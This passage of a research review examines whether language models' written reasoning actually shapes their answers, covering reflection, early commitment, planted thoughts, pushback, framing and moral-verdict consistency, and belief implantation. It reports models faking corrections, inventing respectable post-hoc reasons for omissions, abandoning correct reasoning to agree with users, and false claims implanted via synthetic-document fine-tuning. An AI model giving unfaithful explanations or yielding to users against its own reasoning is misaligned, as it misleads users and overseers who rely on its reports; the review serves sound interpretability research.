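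Training doesn't seem to make reflection much more useful. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model's first answers by 7.7 points, but increased the gain from reflection by only 0.1 points. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points. Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on solutions that contained successful corrections, and the models became no better at correcting themselves. These results weaken the argument that reinforcement learning on mathematics should teach a model to look for its own contradictions. *FoE* (2026) reports that when experimenters inserted a prompt pointing out an error, models were more likely to fake or refuse a correction in their later solutions than in their first.

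However, the first answer a model writes is not the same as the guess it would make without reasoning. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) had three reasoning models answer problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, without reasoning first. Each model made 64 guesses at each problem, and its most common guess was right for at most 3.3 per cent of the problems. After reasoning, the models got 63 to 77 per cent right. On problems like these, the model can't have settled on the right answer before it started writing.

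The guess still affected the reasoning. Dang and colleagues split the problems in half by how far the guesses were from the model's final answer. Chains of thought were 21 to 43 per cent longer in the half where the guesses were further away. The models took about as long to reach their first written answer in both halves, and the extra length came from checking afterwards. This suggests that the difference wasn't simply due to harder problems producing both worse guesses and longer reasoning.

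In another experiment, the researchers deleted the question from the prompt as soon as a model had written its first answer. This cut the remaining reasoning by 31 to 53 per cent, with little effect on accuracy. They suspect that rereading the question leads a model back to its guess, which conflicts with its calculation, so it checks again. If so, the model detects a conflict between two of its own answers, which is the second step of reconciliation, and usually keeps the one it calculated.

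### Answers that settle before the text ends

A model may also reach its answer some time before it writes it down. In March 2026, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this in two large reasoning models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used multiple-choice questions and tried to predict the model's final choice from successive parts of its chain of thought, in three ways:

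- A probe estimated from the model's internal activity which option it would choose.
- A forced answer came from cutting off the reasoning and making the model choose at once.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option the model had settled on, or reported that it hadn't settled on one.

If the probe and the forced answer reveal the final choice before the monitor can, the model has settled on an answer without writing it.

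This happened mostly on easy questions. On MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test that relies heavily on recall, the probes and forced answers were accurate from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues calculated the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement. A value near zero means that the answer became clear from the text about as fast as the model reached it. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

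One easy question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe predicted R1's choice with more than 90 per cent confidence before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change.

Another question was what a line of code would print in Python 3. R1 first favoured the answer that is correct for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90 per cent as R1 considered the options. At step 38, R1 began to discuss the differences between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. This is what the hopeful view predicts. R1 had learned the rules of both versions but applied the right ones only after writing about the difference.

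Changes of direction in the text mostly went with real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 chains of thought on the easy questions, the probe's confidence in R1's final answer stayed at or above 90 per cent. R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a sudden realisation in 2.0 per cent of the steps in those chains, compared with 4.5 per cent in the others. It is less clear whether writing down a doubt changes the model's answer. R1's reconsiderations on easy questions tended to follow shifts in the probe, whereas GPT-OSS tended to change direction in the text first. These patterns depended on how the researchers defined a shift.

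Early answers to easy questions are only weak evidence of rationalization. A model that knows what a term means and then reviews the options three times is wasting tokens, but it isn't defending a belief against contrary evidence. Wrong answers are a better test because the reasoning had something to fix. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) restarted models 50 times from each step of their reasoning and counted how often they reached the same final answer. Models that ended up wrong had rarely been locked into the wrong answer from the start. The study's thinking model reached its wrong answers gradually more often than suddenly.

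Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a more sudden change. They forced an answer after every sentence of the reasoning and recorded the model's confidence, $p_i$, after sentence $i$. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises confidence the most:

$$i^*=\arg\max_i\,(p_i-p_{i-1}).$$

For GPT-OSS 20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. It reached the boundary after 43 to 68 per cent of its tokens, depending on the test, while Gemma 4 26B reached it after 13 to 23 per cent. Both kept writing after that, often with further doubts and checks, but their answers hardly changed.

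The text before the boundary mattered much more. Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to competition problems and checked whether its answer survived:

| Numbers changed | Answer survives changes before the boundary | Answer survives changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is somewhat uneven because the model had a better chance of recovering from changes to the later numbers. When the experimenters changed those numbers, the model could still read its correct working above them. When they changed the earlier numbers, they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no chance to catch the errors. The study also kept only chains of thought that had clearly improved the model's answer, so it doesn't measure how often reasoning matters. It does suggest that, when reasoning matters,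 most of the reasoning that affects the answer comes before the model starts checking it.

### Answers that change when the text changes

Editing numbers can damage an argument, but it doesn't give the model a reason to prefer a different answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) supplied such reasons in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They wrote 50 requests for lists in which models almost always include a particular item, such as Albert Einstein in a list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a thought into the model's reasoning and let the model continue as if it had written the thought itself.

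Half of the planted thoughts gave a plausible reason to leave the item out, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The rest gave an absurd and hateful one, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. Across three models and 45,000 responses, 15,000 of them without a planted thought, the usual item appeared this often:

| Model | No planted thought | Hateful reason | Plausible reason |
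|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

This is strong evidence that an early lean does not fix the answer. A sentence or two was usually enough to overturn even a lean that produced the same item more than 99 times in 100.

But the planted thoughts were closer to orders than to arguments. Each contained an instruction to avoid the item and a reason for doing so, and the two Qwen models followed the instruction about equally often whether the reason was plausible or hateful. There was also no correct list for the model to stick to. The experiment shows that text in the chain of thought can decide an answer, but it doesn't measure how often models write such text unprompted. In the study by Kang and colleagues, models seldom wrote anything that overturned an answer they had already reached.

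Hao and colleagues also asked the models why they had left the item out. Qwen3-8B cited the hateful reason in 1.0 per cent of cases, R1 in 5.1 per cent and Qwen3-235B in 17.9 per cent. In most other cases they invented a more respectable reason, such as a wish to cover a variety of fields. They cited the plausible reasons more often, with Qwen3-235B doing so in 70.9 per cent of cases. The invented explanations are post-hoc rationalization, but the models wrote them after answering, and the reasoning they wrote before answering did influence the answer.

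### Correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer

A model can also reason its way to the correct answer and then give a different one. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, studied this by having a simulated user challenge models that had answered correctly. Over eight rounds, the user expressed doubt, appealed to experts or suggested a wrong answer, but offered no new evidence. In one case, Qwen3-32B had correctly answered an anatomy question with option C. When the user asked whether it was sure, the model reasoned its way back to C, wrote that C was correct, and then answered D.

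Li and colleagues looked at the first round in which the answer to each question became wrong. On two multiple-choice tests, Qwen3-32B's reasoning still supported the right answer in about half of these cases. With thinking turned off, any reasoning it gave supported the right answer in only 13 to 15 per cent. They conclude that reasoning creates the gap between what a model works out and what it answers.

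That conclusion needs some arithmetic, because the model also gave in much less often when it could think. On the general-knowledge test, the figures were roughly:

| | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the answer became wrong | 12% | 30% |
| Reasoning still supported the right answer | 6% | 4% |
| Reasoning gave way too, or was unclear | 6% | 26% |

Thinking removed most of the cases in which Qwen3-32B's reasoning shifted to the user's position, but slightly increased those in which only its answer shifted. Overall, thinking still made the model much harder to argue out of its position, which helps only when that position is right.

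The mismatch is also hard to measure. A language model judged which answer each chain of thought supported, using at most 6,000 characters of it. GPT-4o checked 100 of the judgments that mattered most, agreeing with 86 and clearly disagreeing with only one, but it read the same shortened text. If the cut removed the end of a long chain, both models would have missed a late change in the conclusion.

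Li and colleagues also tried to repair the model's answers by having it rewrite them to match the conclusion of its reasoning. On the general-knowledge test, the repair did harm in 56 per cent of the cases where they tried it and fixed the answer in 13 per cent. They explain that the reasoning under pressure contained the user's wrong option as well as the right one. Some of the chains labelled as holding firm are therefore probably more equivocal than that label suggests.

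The mismatch was less common in arithmetic. On grade-school word problems, Qwen3-32B's reasoning was still correct in 32 per cent of the first wrong answers, though there were only 25 of these. The answer to a sum is usually the last line of the working, so it is less likely to differ from the reasoning. The other models that Li and colleagues tested gave in too rarely to support firm conclusions.

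Newer models seem to adjust their reasoning, as well as their answers, to agree with the user. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama et al., August 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions about images that they had first answered correctly. When the user flatly asserted a wrong answer, the reasoning shifted towards that answer in 31 per cent of cases for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the most robust model, and in 79 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini.

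The researchers then gave each model the reasoning it had written before the user interfered, and let it answer again. On mathematics problems with diagrams, this restored the right answer in 79.2 per cent of the cases where the model had given in. The answer mostly followed the reasoning in these cases, but if the reasoning already stated the answer, the model may only have copied it.

### Similar reasoning followed by opposite answers

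If the reasoning decides the answer, opposite answers should come from noticeably different reasoning. Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, tested this in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (May 2026), using documents that contradicted what models had learned in training. The test covered 200 factual questions and eight models, counting versions with thinking on and off separately. In one setting, the user presented the document as a source that disagreed with the model's earlier answer. In another, the model received instructions to rely on its own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors.

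In 71 cases involving the more obscure facts, a model accepted the document's claim in one setting and rejected it in the other. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and measured how similar the two pieces of reasoning were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average was 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the model gave the same answer both times and 0.140 for reasoning about unrelated questions.

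One question concerned Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer whom the document called a politician. In both settings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled that he had co-discovered a comet in 1965 and taught the guitar. In one, it suggested that a politician might have the same name and accepted the document's claim. In the other, it noted that the claim didn't fit these facts and rejected it.

This resembles the cases in which models answered yes to both of two reversed questions, but the evidence for rationalization is weaker. The model received different instructions in the two settings, so it had a legitimate reason to answer differently. The similarity score also mainly reflects subject matter, so two paragraphs about the same astronomer will score highly even if they contradict each other. Removing references to the document also removes some of the words a model would use to weigh the document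 against its memory. The whole decision depends on the short sentence about a second Tsutomu Seki.

GPT-4o was an exception. Its reasoning was clearly less similar when its answers differed, because it contained specific facts in one setting and an admission of ignorance in the other. Outright contradictions between reasoning and answer were very rare. Among more than 2,000 responses that accepted the document's claim, Jeripity Venkata confirmed only one in which the reasoning concluded that the document was wrong. Li and colleagues found many more such mismatches, perhaps because eight rounds of argument put more pressure on a model than one document does.

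### Which answers depend on the reasoning

Written reasoning affects a model's answer most on tasks the model can't solve without it, such as competition mathematics and difficult science questions. Reconciling estimates that break the rules of probability is probably another such task, since finding the conflict takes calculation. Even on these tasks, most of the influence comes from reasoning written before the first candidate answer, so a model that reconciles two beliefs will probably do so while working towards an answer rather than while checking one.

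On simple recall questions, a model usually has its answer before it starts writing, and the reasoning adds little. It is less clear how much reasoning affects answers on matters of opinion. Text written by an experimenter can easily change these answers, but a model reasoning on its own may never write anything that challenges its first choice. When a user pushes back, a model may work out the right answer in its reasoning but not give it to the user.

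Nearly all of the experiments that cut short or rewrote the reasoning used models with public weights, which let researchers read and edit the whole chain of thought. Hao and colleagues left out closed models because their reasoning tokens aren't public. Many current models show users only a summary, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in the experiments by Filbry and colleagues. Researchers can't insert a thought into a summary and see how the model continues. A summary may also leave out hesitations that would reveal a conflict. Jeripity Venkata found a hint of this in Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose internal reasoning differed more between opposite answers than its explanations to the user did.

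## Whether more thinking makes answers depend less on framing

If reasoning reconciles a model's beliefs, more thinking should bring its answers to two framings of the same question closer together. This is a demanding test because experimenters usually put each framing in a separate conversation. A model deciding whether to bet on a patient's diagnosis has no access to the conversation in which it declined to screen the same patient. Its answers will be consistent only if its reasoning relies on the same facts each time, regardless of the wording.

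Studies of framing make three comparisons that are easy to confuse:

| Comparison | Example | What differs besides the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger and weaker models | GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemma 3 4B | Size, training data, developer and much else |
| A reasoning model and an ordinary model from the same family | DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 | Training |
| One model with more and less thinking | Claude Haiku 4.5 with thinking on and off | Nothing, if the setting works as described |

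These comparisons can give different results. Suppose reinforcement learning makes a model less sensitive to wording even when it answers without thinking first. The reasoning model would then be more consistent than its ordinary counterpart, but switching off its thinking would not change its consistency. Only comparing the same model with thinking on and off isolates the effect of thinking.

### Matched decisions in stronger and weaker models

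The clearest evidence about stronger and weaker models comes from the equivalent instructions that Smolin and Wilder wrote for their nine models. They put each decision in three framings, at four levels of strictness. At the strictest level, the medical instructions were:

- Screen the patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 33.3 per cent.
- Decide whether to screen the patient, given that missing a case costs twice as much as screening someone healthy.
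- Accept or decline a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

Let $p$ be the probability that the patient has the disease. Under the second instruction, failing to screen has an expected cost of $2p$, and screening has an expected cost of $1-p$. Screening is the cheaper choice when

$$1-p<2p,\quad\text{that is, when } p>\tfrac13 .$$

The bet has an expected gain of $2p-(1-p)=3p-1$, which is positive when $p$ is above one-third. A model that puts the probability at 0.4 should therefore screen the patient under both screening instructions and accept the bet. A cost ratio or payoff of $r$ to 1 gives a threshold of $1/(r+1)$. The other levels used ratios of 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

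Smolin and Wilder then estimated the threshold that each model actually used under each framing. In their statistical model, a degree of belief $z$ and a threshold $t$ determine the odds that the model acts:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{act})}{1-\Pr(\text{act})}=\left(\frac{z/(1-z)}{t/(1-t)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

When $z=t$, the model is equally likely to act or not. A larger $\beta$ makes the switch between acting and not acting more abrupt. Suppose $\beta$ is 2 and the model's degree of belief about the patient is 0.4 under both framings. If it follows the instruction and uses a threshold of one-third, it acts 64 per cent of the time. If it uses a threshold of one-half when the same decision is framed as a bet, it accepts 31 per cent of the time.

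The weaker models had clear framing effects, and often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent screening decision. These effects largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder plotted the thresholds of three models, and GPT-5.6 Terra's were closer to the instructed thresholds than those of Gemma 3 4B or Qwen3 32B.

The researchers found a similar result when they fitted their statistical model to decisions under two of the framings and used it to predict decisions under the third. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable language models but became much worse for the less capable ones.

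Even in the weaker models, decisions under all three framings tracked the same hidden degree of belief. Framing may therefore have changed how these models turned a belief into a decision without changing the belief itself. That would be a milder fault than holding two conflicting beliefs about the patient, and a short algebraic correction could fix it.

However, the experiment doesn't show whether thinking provides that algebra, because every prompt told the model to reason before answering. GPT-5.6 Terra also differs from Gemma 3 4B in many ways that could explain its steadiness. For example, it may be better at following instructions. A better test would give one model these decisions with its thinking on and off. Thinking would probably help, because each framing leads to the same threshold by a short calculation.

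### Tokens requested and tokens used

Comparing one model with itself sounds simple, but experimenters can't directly set how long a model thinks. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, recorded both the budgets he requested and the reasoning tokens the models used. He tested seven models from four families in 12,350 calls. He sent the requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to different companies' models. The average number of reasoning tokens per call was:

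| Request | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3 (thinking version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| Budget of 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| Budget of 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| Budget of 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Each model family departed from the requested thinking budget for a different reason. Claude stayed within the limit but usually stopped well short of it, presumably because these questions didn't need 8,000 tokens. OpenAI's models accept only an effort level, so OpenRouter converted each budget into a level, and all three budgets produced the same amount of thinking. Nothing enforced the limit for R1 and Qwen3, and with a budget of 1,024 tokens, 79 per cent of R1's calls and 52 per cent of Qwen3's went over it. These two models also kept thinking when Kraishan asked them not to, so he left those calls out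 of his analysis.

Models from different companies can also reason for very different lengths on similar settings. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared five models with thinking off, or nearly off, and on a light setting. On the light setting, average reasoning length ranged from 33 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a budget of 1,024, to 2,639 for Qwen3.5-397B. Thirty-three tokens is only a sentence or two, which leaves little room to weigh a moral dilemma or find fault with a first impression.

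Researchers who report only budgets could therefore conclude that extra thinking has no effect when the model did no extra thinking. Kraishan avoids this by using the number of recorded tokens to measure thinking, but that number may also be higher because a question is harder or more ambiguous.

### Six biases with and without thinking

Kraishan used 30 short management scenarios from an existing benchmark. Each scenario had a control version and a version designed to trigger one of six human biases, with five scenarios per bias. The models answered each version ten times in each setting, on a scale of 7 or 11 options.

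To measure the effect of a manipulation, Kraishan took the average answer to the control version, $\mu_C$, and the average answer to the altered version, $\mu_T$, and calculated

$$s=k\,\frac{\mu_T-\mu_C}{n-1},$$

where $n$ is the number of options and $k$ is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. If a model's average answer on an 11-point scale moves from 5.0 to 6.6 in that direction, the score is 0.16. The absolute value, $|s|$, measures the size of the shift whichever way it goes.

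Thinking didn't lower $|s|$, which would be close to zero if framing had no effect. GPT-5.1 had an average $|s|$ of 0.299 with thinking on and 0.243 with it off. DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 0.275 and its ordinary model 0.249, and the corresponding figures for Qwen were 0.301 and 0.287. The point estimate for Claude Haiku 4.5 was also slightly higher with thinking. Averaged over the four families, $|s|$ was 0.031 higher with thinking, or about a third of one option on an 11-point scale. A difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = .157).

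The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average difference runs from −0.010 to +0.074. Without thinking, the models' average $|s|$ was about a quarter, so the interval covers anything from a reduction of about 4 per cent to an increase of nearly 30 per cent. This is fairly good evidence that thinking did not greatly reduce $|s|$ overall in these scenarios. The evidence from Claude and GPT-5.1 is the most relevant, because their weights were the same with thinking on and off.

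The small increase could be a side effect of measuring absolute values. Even if a manipulation has no effect, two averages of ten answers will rarely match exactly. If individual answers on an 11-point scale have a standard deviation of one option, chance alone produces an average $|s|$ of about

$$\frac{0.8\sqrt{\tfrac1{10}+\tfrac1{10}}}{10}\approx 0.036 .$$

If thinking doubled that standard deviation, the figure would double too, and a model that ignored the manipulation would appear more susceptible. This inflation is much smaller when the manipulation has a large effect. The inflation is another reason not to conclude that thinking makes models worse.

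Kraishan also looked for a gradual decline in $|s|$ as the number of reasoning tokens rose, but found no reliable decline in any model. For Claude, $|s|$ rose by about 0.003 for each doubling of tokens, which is indistinguishable from zero. For GPT-5.1 it rose by 0.008, which is statistically significant, but Kraishan points out that this in effect compares thinking with not thinking, because all three budgets produced almost the same number of tokens.

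Claude's slope also mostly reflects whether it was thinking at all, because on the scale he used, going from 0 to 620 tokens counts as more than nine doublings, while going from 437 to 620 counts as half of one. R1 and Qwen3 always did some thinking, and its average length hardly changed with the budget. Their results are too uncertain to rule out a decline. For Qwen3, one method of analysis estimated a sizeable fall (0.066 per doubling, p = .213), while another estimated a slope close to zero. The experiment therefore tests whether a few hundred tokens of thinking are better than none, but it provides little evidence about whether thousands are better than hundreds.

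### Shifts in the opposite direction from people's

The direction of the shifts complicates the result. Only anchoring moved the models the way it moves people:

| Bias | Typical human error | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it | +0.163 |
| Availability | Examples that come easily to mind seem more common | −0.035 |
| Escalation of commitment | Past investment keeps people in a failing project | −0.070 |
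| Confirmation bias | People favour evidence for what they already think | −0.139 |
| Framing effect | People take different risks when outcomes appear as gains or as losses | −0.336 |
| Loss aversion | Losses weigh more heavily than equal gains | −0.586 |

The "framing effect" here is one narrow kind of framing. Only the scores for this effect and anchoring differ reliably from zero after correction for the number of tests, although the scores for escalation, confirmation bias and loss aversion were negative in all seven models. The scores for Claude and GPT-5.1 moved slightly further in the negative direction with thinking.

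A negative score looks like overcorrection, as if the model had detected a well-known bias and adjusted too far against it. Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences could cause this, but he didn't test the idea. If he is right, an irrelevant feature of the question can change a model's answer even when the model detects that feature.

The models may have been right to change their answers in the loss-aversion scenarios. Kraishan observes that someone who simply maximised expected value would shift in the same direction. Such a person ignores framing, so they would shift only if the two versions differed in expected value. A model that used its thinking to calculate expected values more accurately would therefore have counted as more biased. This matters for the overall result because the loss-aversion scenarios account for about a third of the average $|s|$.

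Kraishan cites earlier work in which two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and R1, resisted the framing effect better than other models but did no better on other biases. The two findings are compatible if the earlier work counted only errors in the same direction as human errors, because a model that overcorrects would then appear to resist the bias.

### Restating the irrelevant number

Anchoring is the best test of whether thinking helps a model discount irrelevant information, because the irrelevant number is in the prompt and every model shifted towards it. Thinking had no reliable effect on the size of the shift. In another version of the anchoring scenarios, Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The average score fell by 0.015, roughly a tenth of the anchoring effect, and it fell in all five scenarios. Five scenarios are too few to establish such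 a small effect (p = .057), and two of the seven models didn't improve.

Kraishan contrasts this one-line instruction with the thinking budgets, which didn't reliably change anchoring. The contrast is suggestive but weak. Anchoring was strongest in Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking (0.20) and weakest in the thinking version of Qwen3 (0.11), so the results don't rule out some benefit from reasoning. A model can also restate a number without recognising that it is irrelevant. Asking the model to explain which numbers should affect its answer would be closer to reconciliation.

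The study is also limited by having one author, one benchmark, and no models that were among the strongest available when it came out. The longest reasoning for any scenario averaged about 3,400 tokens over repeated calls. A fair summary is that modest amounts of thinking didn't make these models noticeably less sensitive to irrelevant details in management scenarios.

### Low and high effort on medical probabilities

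In February 2026, Yamin and colleagues compared GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning effort, which again keeps the model the same. One of their framings added to a request for a probability the information that they would score the answer by its squared error. If a model believes that the probability is $p$ and reports $q$, its expected error is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p),$$

which is smallest when $q=p$. A model that already reports its belief has no reason to change its answer when it learns about the scoring rule.

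GPT-5 varied least between the two prompts at high effort. But the choice of prompt made little difference to GPT-5 in the first place, so this result doesn't show whether more thinking reduces framing effects.

The test that compared stated probabilities with diagnoses left more room for improvement. On average, adding the diagnosis reduced prediction error slightly less at high effort than at minimal effort, but breaking the averages down by task gives a less tidy result:

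| Task | Minimal effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4% | 9.9% |
| Crying in children | 6.3% | 6.9% |
| Fever in children | −0.1% | 1.9% |
| Diabetes | 0.0% | 0.9% |

A lower figure means that the stated probability better reflects the information about the patient contained in the model's diagnosis. The average improved only because of heart disease, and the other tasks became slightly worse. A second measure, conditional mutual information, also improved most clearly in heart disease, where it fell from 0.145 to 0.075. It also fell in both tasks involving children and rose in diabetes, but the confidence intervals at the two settings overlap for these three tasks.

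Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with one another. Suppose a model thinks that half of a group of patients have a certain symptom, and gives a patient a 30 per cent chance of illness with the symptom and 10 per cent without it. If it doesn't know whether the patient has the symptom, it should put the chance of illness at 20 per cent. Most of the models' answers broke this rule by considerably more than those of a simple statistical predictor trained on the true probabilities. No model, including GPT-5 at high effort, did best throughout.

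### Moral verdicts with thinking on and off

Moral questions are harder to test because there may be no correct answer. Consistency is still measurable, provided that the two framings differ only in ways that shouldn't matter. In May 2026, Madur gave five fairly recent models 100 moral scenarios, three times each with thinking and three times without. The prompt asked for a verdict first and a short explanation afterwards, so without thinking the model had to commit itself before writing any reasons. (Gemini 3 Flash was a partial exception, because its lowest setting still allows a little thinking.)

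Ten pairs of scenarios told the same story in different words. Another ten sets of three changed a demographic detail, such as a person's nationality, religion or age. Madur took the most common of each model's three verdicts and counted how many pairs and triplets contained a disagreement:

| Model | Conflicting pairs: off | Conflicting pairs: on | Conflicting triplets: off | Conflicting triplets: on |
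|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total out of 50 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 |

Thinking reduced the demographic conflicts in three models and increased them in none. Madur considers this a good reason to turn thinking on when fairness matters. But each of the three models improved by only one or two triplets, and the conflicts between differently worded pairs rose from two to four. The combined total fell from 11 to nine out of 100. Chance could explain all of these changes, since the same model on the same setting gave different verdicts on up to seven of the 100 scenarios.

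The demographic details were also sometimes relevant, since they included criminal history and occupation, which might properly affect some moral judgments. In those cases, a model that gives everyone the same verdict is more consistent but not necessarily more reasonable.

Thinking changed a model's verdict in 1 to 9 per cent of scenarios, and changed the ethical theory it named as its basis, such as utilitarianism, in 9 to 19 per cent. The difference may reflect rationalization, with models keeping their verdicts and rewriting the justification, or it may reflect chance variation. A model had six theory labels to choose from but only two verdicts, and its labels also varied more when Madur repeated the same question. A fairer test would compare how often thinking changed the verdict and the label with how often each changes by chance.

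Madur also found that thinking barely changed how much different models agreed with each other across all 100 scenarios. On the 21 scenarios that had divided them most, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. But he chose these scenarios because the models disagreed about them without thinking, so some increase would be likely even if thinking had no effect. Scenarios on which the models had all agreed could only become more divided, and four of them did.

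### Verdicts that depend on who tells the story

Larger changes in presentation have larger effects. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. A separate model rewrote the posts in various ways. The four main models tested were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all without extended thinking. For each post, they had to blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or decline to give a verdict.

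Trivial edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts, about the same share as changed when the models judged the same post again. Changing the point of view, for example by retelling the story in the third person, changed 24.3 per cent. Two people checked 100 of the rewritten posts and judged that all kept the central conflict. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a new narrator can subtly alter what a story implies about someone's intentions, so some of the changed verdicts may be legitimate.

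Changing the instructions had a similar effect. In one version, the models had to write an explanation before the verdict instead of after it, which gives an ordinary model a short chain of thought. This changed 22.8 per cent of verdicts on unaltered posts. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, which sets up the conversation, changed 22.5 per cent. The order of explanation and verdict evidently mattered about as much as the location of the instructions.

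As an exploratory check, the researchers gave 1,200 of the texts to four reasoning models: o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and a version of Claude with extended thinking. Overall, these models' verdicts changed 19.4 per cent of the time, ranging from 17.2 per cent for o3-mini to 22.9 per cent for QwQ-32B. Switching between the structured sets of instructions changed 22 to 28 per cent of the ordinary models' verdicts, so the reasoning models were at best slightly steadier.

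The researchers also compare the 19.4 per cent with the 12.4 per cent of verdicts that changed when ordinary models judged rewritten posts. This comparison is unfair to the reasoning models because their 1,200 texts contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, whereas more than half of the verdicts in the full collection blamed the other party, and those were the most stable. The study also didn't compare any model with its thinking on and off under otherwise equal conditions. It gives good reason to doubt that thinking makes moral verdicts independent of presentation, but it doesn't measure how much thinking helps.

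Madur's results look more encouraging partly because he tested smaller changes. His reworded pairs resemble the trivial edits to the Reddit posts, and changes of that kind made little difference to the verdict in either study. He didn't test changes of narrator. His yes/no verdicts also miss some changes that van Nuenen and Sachdeva could record with five categories. When they rewrote posts, 12.4 per cent of verdicts changed, but only 58 per cent of those changes affected whether the narrator was to blame at all. If they had recorded only that, about 7 per cent of verdicts would have changed.

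The tasks also differ in whether a model can appeal to a familiar principle. A model that considers a dilemma about a citizen and then the same dilemma about an immigrant can reason that nationality shouldn't affect the verdict. It has no comparable principle for deciding how much weight to give a narrator's tone. In one Reddit post, a man had questioned his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea. Three of the four ordinary models blamed nobody when he ended by asking whether he was in the wrong, but three blamed him when he ended by asserting that he had done nothing wrong. The new ending might show that he is less considerate, or it might only be a different way to finish the story.

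The reasoning models often reconsidered such cases without reaching a stable verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva looked for passages in which a model checked its conclusion against the facts or tried another interpretation, and found them in 45.8 per cent of nearly 10,000 chains of thought. For scenarios where this checking occurred under all three sets of instructions, verdicts agreed across the instructions 37.9 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent where it never occurred. The checking probably didn't cause the disagreement, because different models tended to check themselves on the same scenarios, which suggests that ambiguous cases prompted it. Even with this checking, the presentation still influenced the verdicts.

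## Whether reasoning questions beliefs the model holds firmly

Reasoning models often reconsider ambiguous cases, but a firmly held false belief is a harder test because the model has to doubt it without any hint in the question that it is wrong. Experimenters can test this by giving a model a false belief and then letting it reason.

### Implanting a false belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned models on documents that treat a false claim as true. One claim was that cakes should be baked at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). For each claim, they started with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences. A language model then listed kinds of documents that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, came up with ideas for each kind,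 and wrote and revised the documents.

The training set for each claim contained 40,000 of these documents (about 20 million tokens) and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a short marker at the start of each synthetic document, the models tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

The 24 claims ranged from plausible to absurd:

- Some concerned events after the model's original training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. The model had learned nothing that contradicted these.
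- Some concerned earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022.
- Some were technical errors that sound reasonable, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Some contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

The claims outside the first group conflict with something in the original training data, so a model that believes one of them should be able to work out that it is false.

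### How deeply the models believed the claims

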